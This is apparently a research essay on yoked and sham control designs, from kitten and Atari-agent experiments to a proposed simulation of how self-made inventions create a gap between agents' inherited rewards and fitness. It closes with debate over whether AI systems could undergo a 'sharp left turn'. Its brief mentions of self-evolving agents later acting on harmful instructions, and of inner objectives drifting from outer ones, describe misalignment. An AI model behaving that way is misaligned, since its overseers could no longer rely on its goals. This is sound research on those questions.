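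Newer studies have started to narrow down the causes. *SEABench* (2026) criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing agents before and after self-evolution without tracing failures to particular steps in the process, so the failures could be due to chance or other causes. It offers a test that traces failures to those steps in agents that revise their memories and tools over long periods while the model's weights stay fixed.

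*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also keeps the model fixed. In its household setting, agents build up experience on harmless tasks and then receive new, harmful instructions. This design rules out retraining and harmful practice as causes of any change in behavior, but it does not rule out the extra text that agents with memories have to process.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing each stored influence from when it enters an agent's memory, tools or weights to the later decisions it affects. Such influences can lie dormant between sessions or pass from one agent to another. Tracing them would show which stored item caused a failure, but not whether it mattered who made the item.

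## Two experiments that separated causing a change from undergoing it

A researcher can test whether it matters who causes a change by putting two learners through the same events but letting only one cause them. Psychologists call the learner without influence a yoked control. Animal researchers were using such controls by the 1960s, and in 2021 a team at DeepMind and Google applied the idea to programs that play video games. Genesis, an artificial-life platform, instead uses a sham control, in which an action uses energy but has no effect.

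### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether a young animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes. In their 1963 experiment, they raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked, and a mechanical link carried the other through the same movements. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten's steps affected what they saw. Comparing walking kittens with kittens that sat still would not have isolated the effect of self-movement, because the walking kittens would also have seen more.

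Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The walkers could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for learning to guide behaviour by sight.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the passengers had become timid or sluggish by giving each kitten both experiences. One eye received light while the kitten walked, and the other received light while the kitten was carried. The kittens later succeeded at the cliff when using the first eye but failed when using the second, which general timidity could not explain.

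*Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) describes a replication that weakens the original conclusion. Some passive kittens watched moving toy cars, and others could start their own cart but not walk. Both groups reacted correctly to the cliff, so the passengers in 1963 may have failed because they had no reason to pay attention. But these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, which gave them some influence over what they saw.

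Yoking takes control away from the passenger kitten and also scrambles the link between its movement and what it sees. A walking kitten sees the room move as it steps, while a passenger that moves its legs sees motion unrelated to them. Froese and Ortiz-Garin argue that either the lack of control or the scrambled link could explain poor learning.

One experiment used 35 pairs of blindfolded people to try to separate causing a change from undergoing it. Each pair held devices fixed to one sliding bar, which vibrated according to the distance of objects above it. One person moved the bar and the other's hand went along with it, so both felt the same movements and vibrations. They then judged which of two objects was wider. Moving the bar gave no clear advantage, although several participants said they had used strategies that did not involve sensing space.

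### Programs that learn from another's play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel for programs that play Atari games. Each program has a neural network that estimates the value of every available action, meaning the future reward it can expect after taking that action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. In what the researchers call tandem learning, two such agents train together:

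1. The active agent plays and stores its latest million steps in a memory.
2. The training program draws a batch of steps from this memory.
3. Both agents' networks learn from that batch by the same rule.
4. After every million steps of play, each agent plays test games on its own. The passive agent does not learn from its test games.

Across 57 games, the passive agent usually did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in, on average, more than 75% of the situations in the active agent's memory. Two agents choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time with four actions and 94% with 18, the most any Atari game offers.

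The two networks started with different random weights. If they had started with the same weights and learned from the same batches, they would have stayed identical, and the passive agent would have played exactly as well as the active one. Generating the data therefore has no effect by itself. It helps the active agent because the data include the results of its own mistakes, but not of the different mistakes the passive agent makes.

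Suppose a game offers two moves, left and right. The active agent has learned that left is worth 10 and right is worth 4, so it goes left 99 times out of 100. The passive agent sees plenty of data about left and correctly values it at 10, but it sees very little about right, and its network wrongly estimates that value at 12. In its test games it goes right and scores 4. An active agent with the same estimate would also go right, but it would learn from the low score and correct the estimate.

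### Why the passive agent failed

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, in which an agent learns partly from its own estimates. After each action, it moves that action's value towards

reward received + discount × estimated value of the next action

where the discount is a number slightly below 1. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier actions that lead there. The researchers replaced the passive agent's targets with those of the active agent. The passive agent then stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger without being their main cause.

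Data coverage mattered more. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's, because the data included more moves that a good player avoids. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the agent's previous move, made no substantial difference. A larger memory for the passive agent mostly delayed its decline.

The remaining cause was function approximation, which means estimating values with a network instead of a table that has a separate entry for every situation and action. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but updating a network also changes its estimates for actions that are rare in its training data. The gap between the agents shrank as the researchers made the passive agent share more of the active agent's network. When the passive agent trained only the last of five layers, it did as well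 as the active one. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so the gap was not simply due to too little training.

Poor coverage, combined with a network's tendency to extrapolate, explains most of the failure. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from the original's games. At first the copy had the same weights as the original, so the data came from the same strategy the copy would have used. Even so, the copy's scores soon fell in all but the easiest games.

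The forked version shows that an agent can lose a skill by studying a record of that skill, though it does not compare two learners, since the original had stopped learning. In one variant, the copy only had to predict the scores that followed the original's moves. It did so accurately, but its play still collapsed when it used its predictions to choose moves, because those for rarely tried moves were wrong.

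In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in agents that learn a model of their world and practise inside it. They ran active and passive agents on 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Its training data had covered the places along its route a median of 650 times, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's route. Even tiny differences in starting weights made tandem agents do worse.

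Passive agents sometimes do as well as active ones. Some that had all the data from the start learned faster than the active agent, and passive agents had no trouble with one simple game. When the data came from an agent rewarded for exploring, tandem agents did about as well in most tasks as the agent that collected it. Letting tandem agents generate about 10% of their own data also generally restored performance. Training only on data from expert play made performance worse, because experts seldom visit the places where a beginner goes wrong.

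### What this means for a yoked population

Both agents in a tandem pair learn from the same reward, so the passive agent scores low because it learns badly. A population that lives through changes another population made could also learn badly. If it then had fewer offspring than the population that made the changes, a researcher might wrongly blame its inherited rewards.

In a yoked population, the researcher can replay only the changes to the world and let the agents forage, mate and use artefacts for themselves. These agents would then see the results of their own choices, unlike the passive Atari agents, which could not learn from their own play.

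A lack of control may affect later learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) recounts a 1967 experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, while the other dog's panel did nothing. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the dogs whose panels had done nothing did not learn to escape.

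The psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that yoked designs are biased, because the timing of events suits the animal that controls them. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes a similar situation in teaching, where one pupil gets help tailored to their needs and a yoked partner gets the same help. Suppose each pupil is stuck half the time, independently of the other, and a hint is useful only to a pupil who is stuck. The first pupil can use every hint but the partner can use only half of them, and testing more pairs would not remove this difference.

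One remedy is to use each animal as its own yoked control. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, mice received a shock after every eighth press of one lever. The researchers recorded when each mouse was shocked, then delivered shocks to the same mouse with the same timing while it had access to a different lever, where pressing had no effect on the shocks.

Schulz used identical copies of a small language model, so the individuals likewise did not differ at the start. The copies were paired, and in each round of a game, each copy answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair had control over its rewards. It usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and seldom for anything else. The other copy was yoked to the first and received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task, and the copy that had been in control improved faster in all eight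 pairs.

The yoked copies could have learned more slowly than the copies with control because lacking control harmed them or because having it helped the others. To find out which, Schulz added a third group of copies that received no reward training during the game. The yoked copies learned about as fast as this group and the copies with control learned faster, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of control. Without the third group, the slower learning of the yoked copies would have looked like the helplessness of the dogs.

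Much of the benefit came from the answers that the copies with control had practised. To remove this difference, Schulz ran 16 more pairs in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. Again, the copy whose rewards depended on its answers learned a new task faster in every pair. A population that makes its own changes might likewise become better at learning than one that only undergoes them. The effect would probably be smaller, though, because agents in a yoked population would still earn reward through their own actions.

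### Genesis and the chemical that changed nothing

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested whether agents that can alter their surroundings evolve more complex behaviour. The world is a 128 by 128 grid in which two chemicals react and spread. Each of 512 agents can move, do nothing or secrete a third chemical into the cells around it. This third chemical has a half-life longer than an agent's lifetime, so later agents inherit what earlier ones released.

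Secreting uses 0.05 units of an agent's energy. In the sham arm, agents lose this energy but the program adds no chemical to the world. Sharma ran each arm ten times for 50,000 generations.

| Average over ten runs | Real secretion | Sham secretion |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the secreted chemical | 0.48 | 0 |
| Complexity of agents' action sequences | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Growth in complexity of behaviour | 0 | 0 |

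The complexity score in the second row is lower when a sequence of actions repeats the same patterns. The score was the same in both arms, so the agents did not noticeably change their behaviour in response to the chemical. Sharma concludes that niche construction alone is not enough to make complexity grow.

That conclusion may be too broad. In a companion paper, Sharma's list of what the agents can sense contains only the two original chemicals and their own energy. If they could not sense the chemical they secreted, no policy could have responded to it. Sharma also attributes any possible difference between the arms to the information the chemical carries, which suggests that it neither feeds nor poisons the agents. Secreting a chemical that agents cannot sense and that does not affect their survival would leave selection unchanged, and would not count as niche construction as biologists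 define it. The sham control in the language-model world TerraLingua worked better in this respect, because agents in the ordinary version could read the artefacts.

The result is even less informative about goals. An agent's genome fixes how it acts in each situation, so the agent has no inner reward to learn from, and there is no shortfall from a goal to measure. The experiment also measured the complexity of behaviour instead of the number of offspring. Survival rates would have been hard to interpret too, because Genesis adjusts its constraints to keep 70–90% of the population viable. If the chemical had made survival harder, Genesis would have relaxed the constraints and hidden some of the harm.

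A later version replaced the genomes with networks that could grow by mutation, and protected new designs by grouping similar agents into species. In four preliminary runs of 5,000 generations, the real and sham arms did diverge in genome complexity and number of species. This is too little evidence to establish an effect, but it suggests the earlier result may have depended on how the earlier agents were built.

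### Sham and yoked controls

A sham control removes the environmental change to test whether the change matters. A yoked control keeps the change but removes the agents' influence over it, to test whether it matters that the agents caused it.

| Population | Agents can pay for the action | Their action changes the world | The world changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sham control | Yes | No | No |
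| Yoked control | Yes | No | Yes, just as the makers changed it |

An experiment with sham, yoked and maker populations can divide the effect of a self-made change into two parts. Suppose agents average 3.9 surviving offspring in the sham population, 2.6 in the yoked population and 1.6 among the makers. The makers average 2.3 fewer than the sham population. Living in the changed world accounts for 3.9 − 2.6 = 1.3 of that difference, and having influence over the changes accounts for 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0. The environment-only hypothesis predicts that the second number is zero. The pacing hypothesis predicts that it is negative, because changes arrive when the makers are ready for them and may come at a bad time for anyone else. Under the pacing hypothesis, the bias that Church identified is part of the effect under study.

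Neither control holds everything else constant. Secreting brings no benefit in a sham population, so selection may favour agents that save energy by stopping. Sharma does not report how often agents secreted in each arm. Schulz's yoked copies had a similar reason to change. In the first experiment, answering B on the first turn carried a small penalty, and the copies without control mostly learned to avoid it. A researcher should therefore record how often agents perform the action as well as what they lose by performing it.

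In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) yoked whole populations by the timing of their births and deaths. They used Polyworld, a simulation in which agents with evolving neural networks eat, fight and mate. They recorded when every birth and death occurred in ten runs, then repeated each run from the same starting conditions, keeping the times of births and deaths but choosing the parents and victims at random. Population size followed the same course in each pair of runs, but in the repeat an agent's behaviour had no effect on whether it survived or reproduced.

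At first, the complexity of the agents' neural activity grew faster with natural selection. But after about 7,000 of the 30,000 steps, the randomly chosen populations overtook the others, because selection had settled on a simpler solution that was good enough. Without the control, researchers could easily have credited selection with complexity that chance alone could produce. Yaeger and colleagues replayed only births and deaths, so the experiment does not show what happens when a population inherits another's changes to the world.

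## A yoked experiment for whole populations

Nobody has yet run a yoked experiment on a population whose agents inherit an inner reward and invent things. Most of the components needed for one already exist in the earlier simulations, and a study of digital parasites shows how to record what one evolving population experienced and replay it to another.

### Hosts that faced recorded parasites

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida, a simulation whose organisms are small programs that copy their own code with occasional errors. Hosts get resources by computing any of nine logic functions. A parasite can infect a host if the two share at least one function, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts therefore gain by switching to functions that few parasites can compute, and these tend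 to be more complex. The most complex function evolved in 17 of 50 host populations that lived with evolving parasites and in none of 50 that lived without them.

The researchers saved the parasites' genomes every 1,000 time units (about 16 host generations at the starting rate). They then exposed new host populations to the same succession of parasites. Each newborn parasite received a random genome from the saved list for that time instead of its parent's, so the mix of parasites changed as it had in the original run, whatever the new hosts did. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.

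Zaman and colleagues conclude that the back-and-forth between hosts and parasites played a major role. But part of the gap may simply reflect many hosts spending more time without parasites, because the recorded parasites died out in 30 runs and the original ones in 12. The hosts had no inner reward, so the study could measure their complexity but not a goal shortfall.

### Agents that can build

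In the proposed experiment, each agent would inherit the starting weights of the network that chooses its actions and an inner reward that assigns values to sensations such as sweetness and warmth. Agents would learn during their lives, and newborns could watch anyone nearby. Agents would choose when to mate, and each child would use some of its parents' energy, so births would depend on behaviour.

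Agents can also combine materials into objects that last for generations and can be used by anyone, even without knowing the recipe. Each object has 20 properties, some of which produce sensations while others supply energy or affect fertility. In natural objects such as wild fruit, sweetness and energy go together. The program calculates them separately for built objects, so a recipe can yield one without the other. The researcher makes sweet but useless objects possible, but the agents may or may not discover them.

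The population first evolves for many generations with building switched off, which gives selection time to shape the reward. The researcher saves the result as the founding population and measures its goal shortfall. The researcher then switches building on, and the program records every object that agents make, move or destroy at each step.

The recording covers built objects but not food. If it also restored every berry to its recorded place, a receiving population could eat the same berry again and again. The receivers cannot change the recorded stock of objects, because using an object doesn't wear it out and objects decay on a fixed schedule.

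### Five arms

An arm is a set of runs under the same conditions. Building uses the same amount of energy in all five arms, but it has an effect only in arm A.

| Arm | Inherited reward | Does building work? | Changes to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: makers | Original | Yes | The population's own |
| B: receivers | Original | No | A's recording |
| C: receivers with another reward | Different | No | A's recording |
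| D: random change | Original | No | Random, but matched to A's in size and timing |
| E: no change | Original | No | None |

The main result for each run is how far the goal shortfall has risen since the start. In arm E nobody alters the world, so any rise there has another cause, such as drift in the reward genes. Comparing arms D and E shows whether changes to the world do harm even when they have no particular direction.

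**Authorship (A against B).** Arm B has the same founding genes as A but needs fresh random numbers, because with the same ones it would repeat A's history exactly. Whenever an agent spent resources to build something, the recording would put the same object in place, so the runs would stay identical, like tandem learners that start with identical weights. Such a repeat run is a good test of the software. With fresh random numbers, B's members live different lives from A's, but objects still appear on A's schedule. Comparing A with B therefore shows what happens when changes no longer depend on what the population does.

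Right after an invention, the goal shortfall should be nearly the same in both arms, because it depends on the reward and the environment. Differences can develop later if selection changes the two rewards differently, or if agents begin to treat one another differently. Makers, unlike receivers, can also spend time building things they enjoy. To remove this last difference, the researcher can copy a saved state from each arm, switch off building in both copies and measure the shortfall again.

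Comparing B with C helps show how much of the harm depends on the receiver's reward. Arm C's agents might be rewarded for warmth, where the original reward is for sweetness. If A's agents fill the world with sweet, useless objects, C's agents will mostly ignore them. But if the objects cover land where food used to grow, agents in both arms will go hungry. Subtracting C's rise from B's removes much of this shared damage and leaves mainly the harm that works through the reward.

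The two rewards should guide agents about equally well before anyone builds, but agents with one reward might still be easier to mislead. The researcher should therefore run makers with each reward and play every recording to both kinds of receiver. Suppose the sweetness-seekers' recordings raise the shortfall by 2.0 offspring in sweetness-seekers and 0.8 in warmth-seekers, and the warmth-seekers' recordings raise it by 1.6 in warmth-seekers and 0.6 in sweetness-seekers. The match between the artefacts and the receiver's own reward then adds 1.2 offspring to the shortfall for the sweetness-seekers' recordings and 1.0 for the warmth-seekers', or 1.1 on average.

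**Direction of change (B against D).** To match the size of random changes to A's, the researcher must first define size. The researcher can measure how far each of an object's 20 properties differs from that of a typical natural object, scaling each property by its natural variation. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If an object has 3 more units of sweetness, 4 fewer units of energy and no other difference, the size of the change is √(9 + 16) = 5. In an object with a random change of the same size, sweetness would typically differ by only 5/√20, or about 1.1 units, in either direction.

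Drawing a new random direction for every object would make D too mild. A hundred shifts of size 1 in the same direction add up to 100, while a hundred in random directions add up to about 10. Choosing one random rotation for each run and applying it to every object in the recording would be better. This preserves the size and timing of A's changes and how consistently they point one way, but alters their direction. Some rotated objects will be impossible to produce with any recipe, but the program can insert them anyway.

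### What each hypothesis predicts

The environment-only hypothesis predicts equal rises in A and B, provided that the reward genes and the way agents treat one another stay similar. It doesn't predict how B will compare with C, which has different rewards, or with D, which has a different environment.

The search hypothesis predicts a larger rise in B than in C or D, because B receives objects selected by a population with the same reward as B. It also predicts similar rises in A and B at first. If the rewards later evolve apart, A may do worse than B, because A's inventions will follow A's new reward while B's recording will not.

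The pacing hypothesis predicts that A's shortfall will rise less than B's, because A's changes arrive when its members are ready for them. As a further test, an extra group of receivers could get all of A's objects on the first day. The hypothesis predicts that this group would do worse than B. Laland and Brown's view that humans build a world largely to suit themselves also suggests that B should do better than D, because a world built to suit agents with B's reward should also be good for their fitness.

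Two of these hypotheses could be right at once. Suppose the shortfall rises by 2.3 offspring in A, 2.2 in B, 0.9 in C, 0.8 in D and 0.1 in E. A given world would then have almost the same effect whoever made it, which fits the environment-only hypothesis. But changes guided by the makers' reward would have made the world much more harmful than random changes of the same size, which fits the search hypothesis. Rises of 0.5 in A and 1.4 in B would instead favour the pacing hypothesis.

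Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, propose a similar comparison for developing animals and artificial agents. A yoked individual should turn out much like the one that controlled the events if stimulation alone shapes development, but the two should diverge if interaction shapes it.

### When the recording no longer fits

The recording doesn't adjust to changes in the population receiving it. If disease halves population B, objects still arrive at the rate recorded from a thriving population A. If A dies out halfway through, the recording ends there. The researcher should decide beforehand to compare all five arms at the last step that A reached, and to report extinctions separately. Dropping the runs in which A died out would remove the most harmful inventions from the experiment.

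B's agents may also settle far from where A's agents built, and would then seem to cope well with objects they rarely encountered. The program should record how much of its life each agent spends within reach of a built object, so that the researcher can tell resistance from lack of contact.

Genetic divergence is harder to handle because it is partly an effect of the treatment. After 100 generations, B's reward may differ from A's because selection acted differently or because of chance mutations. One solution is to run the experiment twice, with the reward genes frozen in one run and free to evolve in the other. If A and B differ only when the genes can evolve, authorship has its effect through selection on the reward. A shorter version would be to copy A's population just before a major invention and follow the copy as a receiver for a few generations, which leaves little time for the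 genes to diverge.

Biologists use frozen ancestors for a similar purpose. *Host–Pathogen Coevolution* describes an experiment in which hosts and a bacterium evolved either together or against an unchanging opponent from a frozen stock. The researchers then tested evolved hosts against ancestral bacteria and ancestral hosts against evolved bacteria. The same cross-test would work here. If agents saved from the founding population have a large goal shortfall in A's final world and A's final agents have a small one there, A's reward has adapted to its inventions.

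A recording of an opponent or machine should store its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, rather than its movements. A predator that replayed recorded movements would chase prey that is no longer there, but one that follows its recorded policy can hunt whatever it finds. Zaman and colleagues took this approach with their parasites, which could infect any suitable host they met. A robot like JaxLife's would need its recorded program for the same reason.

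Receivers may also learn less well. In A, an inventor can show its neighbours how pleasant a new object is, while in B the object appears when no one there has used it. In the earlier ten-step example, if A's agents used the artefact for six steps and B's for three, A would average 1.6 offspring and B 2.8. The makers would seem to have suffered more, although the goal shortfall would be 4 in both arms.

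Poor learning could also make B look worse. For example, its agents might never learn to find food among the new objects, although they can learn from their own actions, unlike the passive Atari players of Ostrovski and colleagues. Only the goal shortfall allows a fair comparison. Training one set of rare variants on births and another on the inherited reward, at ten points in each of 125 runs, would take 2,500 training jobs.

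### Church's objection

Church's 1964 objection means that a yoked comparison can show a difference even when control over events has no effect. Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, illustrates this with an experiment in which people learned to blink before a puff of air reached their eye. A well-timed blink prevented the puff. Each person had a partner who received puffs on the same trials as they did, no matter how the partner blinked. The people whose blinks could prevent the puff learned to blink more reliably than their partners, which might suggest that control helps learning.

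But a puff affects some people more than others. The person in control receives puffs only when their own blinks fail to prevent them, while the partner may receive more or fewer than their own blinking would have allowed. Cormier tested whether this bias could explain the difference in three experiments with 228 rabbits, using matched partners, partners yoked in both directions and animals yoked to their own records, among other arrangements, and concluded that the bias, not control, caused the difference in rabbits.

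The same can happen to populations. Suppose half of them learn quickly and half slowly, and each invents something new only after it has adapted to its last invention. The makers then lose nothing. If the researcher pairs makers and receivers at random, a quarter of the pairs have a quick maker and a slow receiver. Inventions arrive too fast for these receivers, which lose 2 offspring per agent, while the other receivers lose nothing. Receivers therefore lose an average of 0.5 offspring per agent, although each would have lost nothing if paired with a maker that learned at the same speed.

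Yoking in both directions can expose the problem. Each population makes changes in one run and receives its partner's changes in another. In a mixed pair, the slow population loses 2 offspring as a receiver and the quick one loses none. If making the changes were itself an advantage, we would expect both to do worse as receivers. But swapping roles does not cancel the bias, because receivers in mixed pairs still lose an average of 1 offspring. Church later concluded that no modification could repair the yoked design.

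Yoking an animal to its own record removes differences between individuals. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, mice still avoided the lever that caused shocks more than the lever that merely accompanied them, so control mattered. But each mouse always received the recorded shocks after the ones it had caused, and the earlier shocks may have affected its response to the later ones.

A simulation can avoid this problem of order by starting B from an exact copy of A's founders, which have never encountered a built object. The researcher can then exchange recordings between different founding populations to measure how much harm comes from a mismatch between maker and receiver.

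Chance will still make some copies learn more slowly than the originals. The pacing hypothesis concerns this mismatch, so the researcher should measure it. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding*, the teaching study described earlier, separates help that happens to suit a yoked pupil from help that does not. The researcher could likewise separate objects that arrive after most receivers have mastered the previous one from objects that arrive sooner. If the early arrivals do most of the harm, timing is the likely cause.

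### How many runs

A run with 500 agents provides one observation of what happens to a population, not 500, because the agents share a world, learn from one another and descend from the same ancestors. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from a single network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting them as separate units is called pseudoreplication. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for interacting copies of a language model.

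The mistake can easily create a false result. Suppose the number of offspring per agent has a standard deviation of 2 within a run, and the averages of runs in the same arm have a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher who compares one run of 500 agents from each arm and treats the agents as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference. A gap of 0.4 would then look highly significant, although two runs of the same arm typically differ by more than that.

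Long runs do not solve this. Sharma adds up the lengths of all the Genesis runs and calls the outcome a million-generation null result, but the comparison still has ten runs per arm.

For a comparison of two arms, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

Here SD is the standard deviation between runs, and the difference is the smallest one the researcher wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 0.5 offspring and a difference of 0.4,

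n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.16 = 24.5

which means about 25 runs per arm, or 125 in total. The usual t-test needs 26, because it has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. Each set of five runs, one from each arm, should have its own separately evolved founders. Otherwise the results might apply only to one founding population.

The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it were 1.0, each arm would need about 98 runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions. That could easily happen here, because a goal shortfall may stay near zero in some runs and jump in others.

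Testing all three main contrasts gives three chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement to 33 runs per arm. Pairing runs lowers the requirement. If the results of A and B correlate at 0.5 across sets, the difference within a pair varies less, and about 13 pairs are enough for that contrast.

Published studies of agent societies often use fewer runs. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of language-model agents that compete or cooperate for energy, used five runs per setting and acknowledges weak statistical power. With the assumptions above, five runs per arm would reliably detect only differences of about one offspring or more. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs and uses 30.

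Too many runs can also mislead. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) points out that simulations can produce so many replicates that they overwhelm traditional tests. With about 9,800 runs per arm, a difference of 0.02 offspring would usually be statistically significant, even though it would hardly matter. Before the experiment begins, the researcher should therefore choose the smallest difference worth detecting.

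This choice also matters if A and B turn out alike, because a non-significant result does not by itself support the environment-only hypothesis. With 25 runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 offspring on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference of 0.05 would rule out a true difference of 0.4 but not one of 0.3.

Comparing extinction rates requires larger samples because each run shows only whether the population went extinct. In an earlier Genesis experiment, Sharma found that 7 of 12 runs stayed active after an explicit fitness score was removed, but the confidence interval for that proportion ran from 30% to 82.5%. To detect a rise in the extinction rate from 20% to 40% with the same power, the yoked experiment would need about 80 runs per arm.

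## What the cases share and what they show about AI systems

A simulation needs five features to test whether self-made change breaks an outer objective in a distinct way. The table shows which of these features each main case has.

| Case | Outer loop | Separate inner reward | Cultural accumulation | Lasting artefacts | Control for origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history | Natural selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
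| Creatures with inherited goals (1992) | Births and deaths | Yes, inherited | No | No | No |
| Agents that unlearned mating (2008) | Births and deaths | Yes, set by researchers | No | No | No |
| Hosts facing recorded parasites (2014) | Births and deaths | No | No | No | Yes, by replay |
| Hide-and-seek (2019) | Training | No | No | Until the game ends | No |
| Paired Atari players (2021) | Training | No | No | No | Yes, by yoking |
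| JaxLife (2024) | Births and deaths | No | Little sign of it | Land and robots | No |
| Learners that watch the last generation (2024) | Training, no births | No | Yes | No | No |
| Language models that train themselves (2025) | Earlier safety training | In some experiments | Within one agent | Notes and tools | No |
| Language-model agents that leave texts (2026) | Births and deaths | No fixed reward | Yes | Texts | Sham only |
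| Genesis (2026) | Selection over generations | No | No | A chemical | Sham only |

None of the simulations has all five ingredients, and no other study seems to combine them. Human history has all of them except a control. Only the two oldest simulations in the table, by Ackley and Littman and by Griffioen and colleagues, combine births with a separate inner reward, and neither has culture. *TerraLingua* has births, culture and artefacts, but its agents choose their own goals. The two cases with a real control for origin, the parasites and the Atari players, have neither culture nor a separate reward.

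Research habits explain some of these gaps. Hamon and colleagues, whose foraging agents lived in a world that never reset, point out that reinforcement learning normally assumes the environment provides rewards for a task. An animal's rewards come from its own body and evolved to guide its learning. Most training also resets the world after each episode, so no generation inherits the changes earlier ones made.

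*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, calls a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness. When agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave, so there is no fixed reward for evolution to converge on. A goal shortfall could therefore grow even in a population that never builds anything.

Cultural transmission is easy to add to simulations that use language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents play a game in which they can give resources to one another. After each generation, the researchers discard the agents with the fewest resources and show the survivors' strategies to the newcomers. The simulation therefore has both selection and culture, but every generation plays the same game and inherits only strategies.

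### Why the human break might not carry over

Suppose the proposed five-arm experiment found that inventions guided by a population's own reward did far more harm than random changes. Quintin Pope gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would follow the same course. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes humanity's leap in ability to a peculiarly wasteful feature of evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden rise in an AI system's abilities that its good conduct does not survive.)

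Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Culture allowed humans to keep some of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update in that time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

AI developers lose far less learning than evolution did, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run, while evolution ran billions of brief ones and deleted the results. Pope concedes that each new model starts from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering what they learned would bring a modest gain.

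Pope argues that to repeat the human break, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another, because a modern child is a new learner who trains in the modern world from birth. The agents in most of these simulations also start learning from scratch each generation. A goal shortfall among them would therefore show what new learners learn from an old reward in a changed world, rather than how an AI model behaves in an unfamiliar situation after its training has stopped.

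An invention that satisfies the inner reward without improving fitness would create a goal shortfall even in a population that advanced slowly. This part of the argument limits what a simulation can show more than the part about speed does, where the calculation about culture explains why human abilities rose so suddenly.

### Two replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on Pope's essay that animals do pass on what they learn. Some birds teach their young to find food, and beavers leave dams behind. Passing on knowledge is so useful that many species have evolved ways to do it. Kulveit therefore thinks that evolving this ability could not by itself have made humans exceptional.

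Kulveit later argued that nobody understands the history of culture well enough to draw Pope's conclusion. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), an essay meant to reconcile the two sides, lists symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures as candidates for the decisive innovation. Researchers cannot check whether AI development has an equivalent until they know which one was decisive.

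Pope and Kulveit could both be partly right. Suppose each generation makes ten discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. Its total knowledge levels off at

10 / (1 − share passed on)

which is 20 discoveries if the share is 50%, 100 if it is 90%, and 1,000 if it is 99%. A species could have had some culture for a very long time and then gained enormously from slightly better copying.

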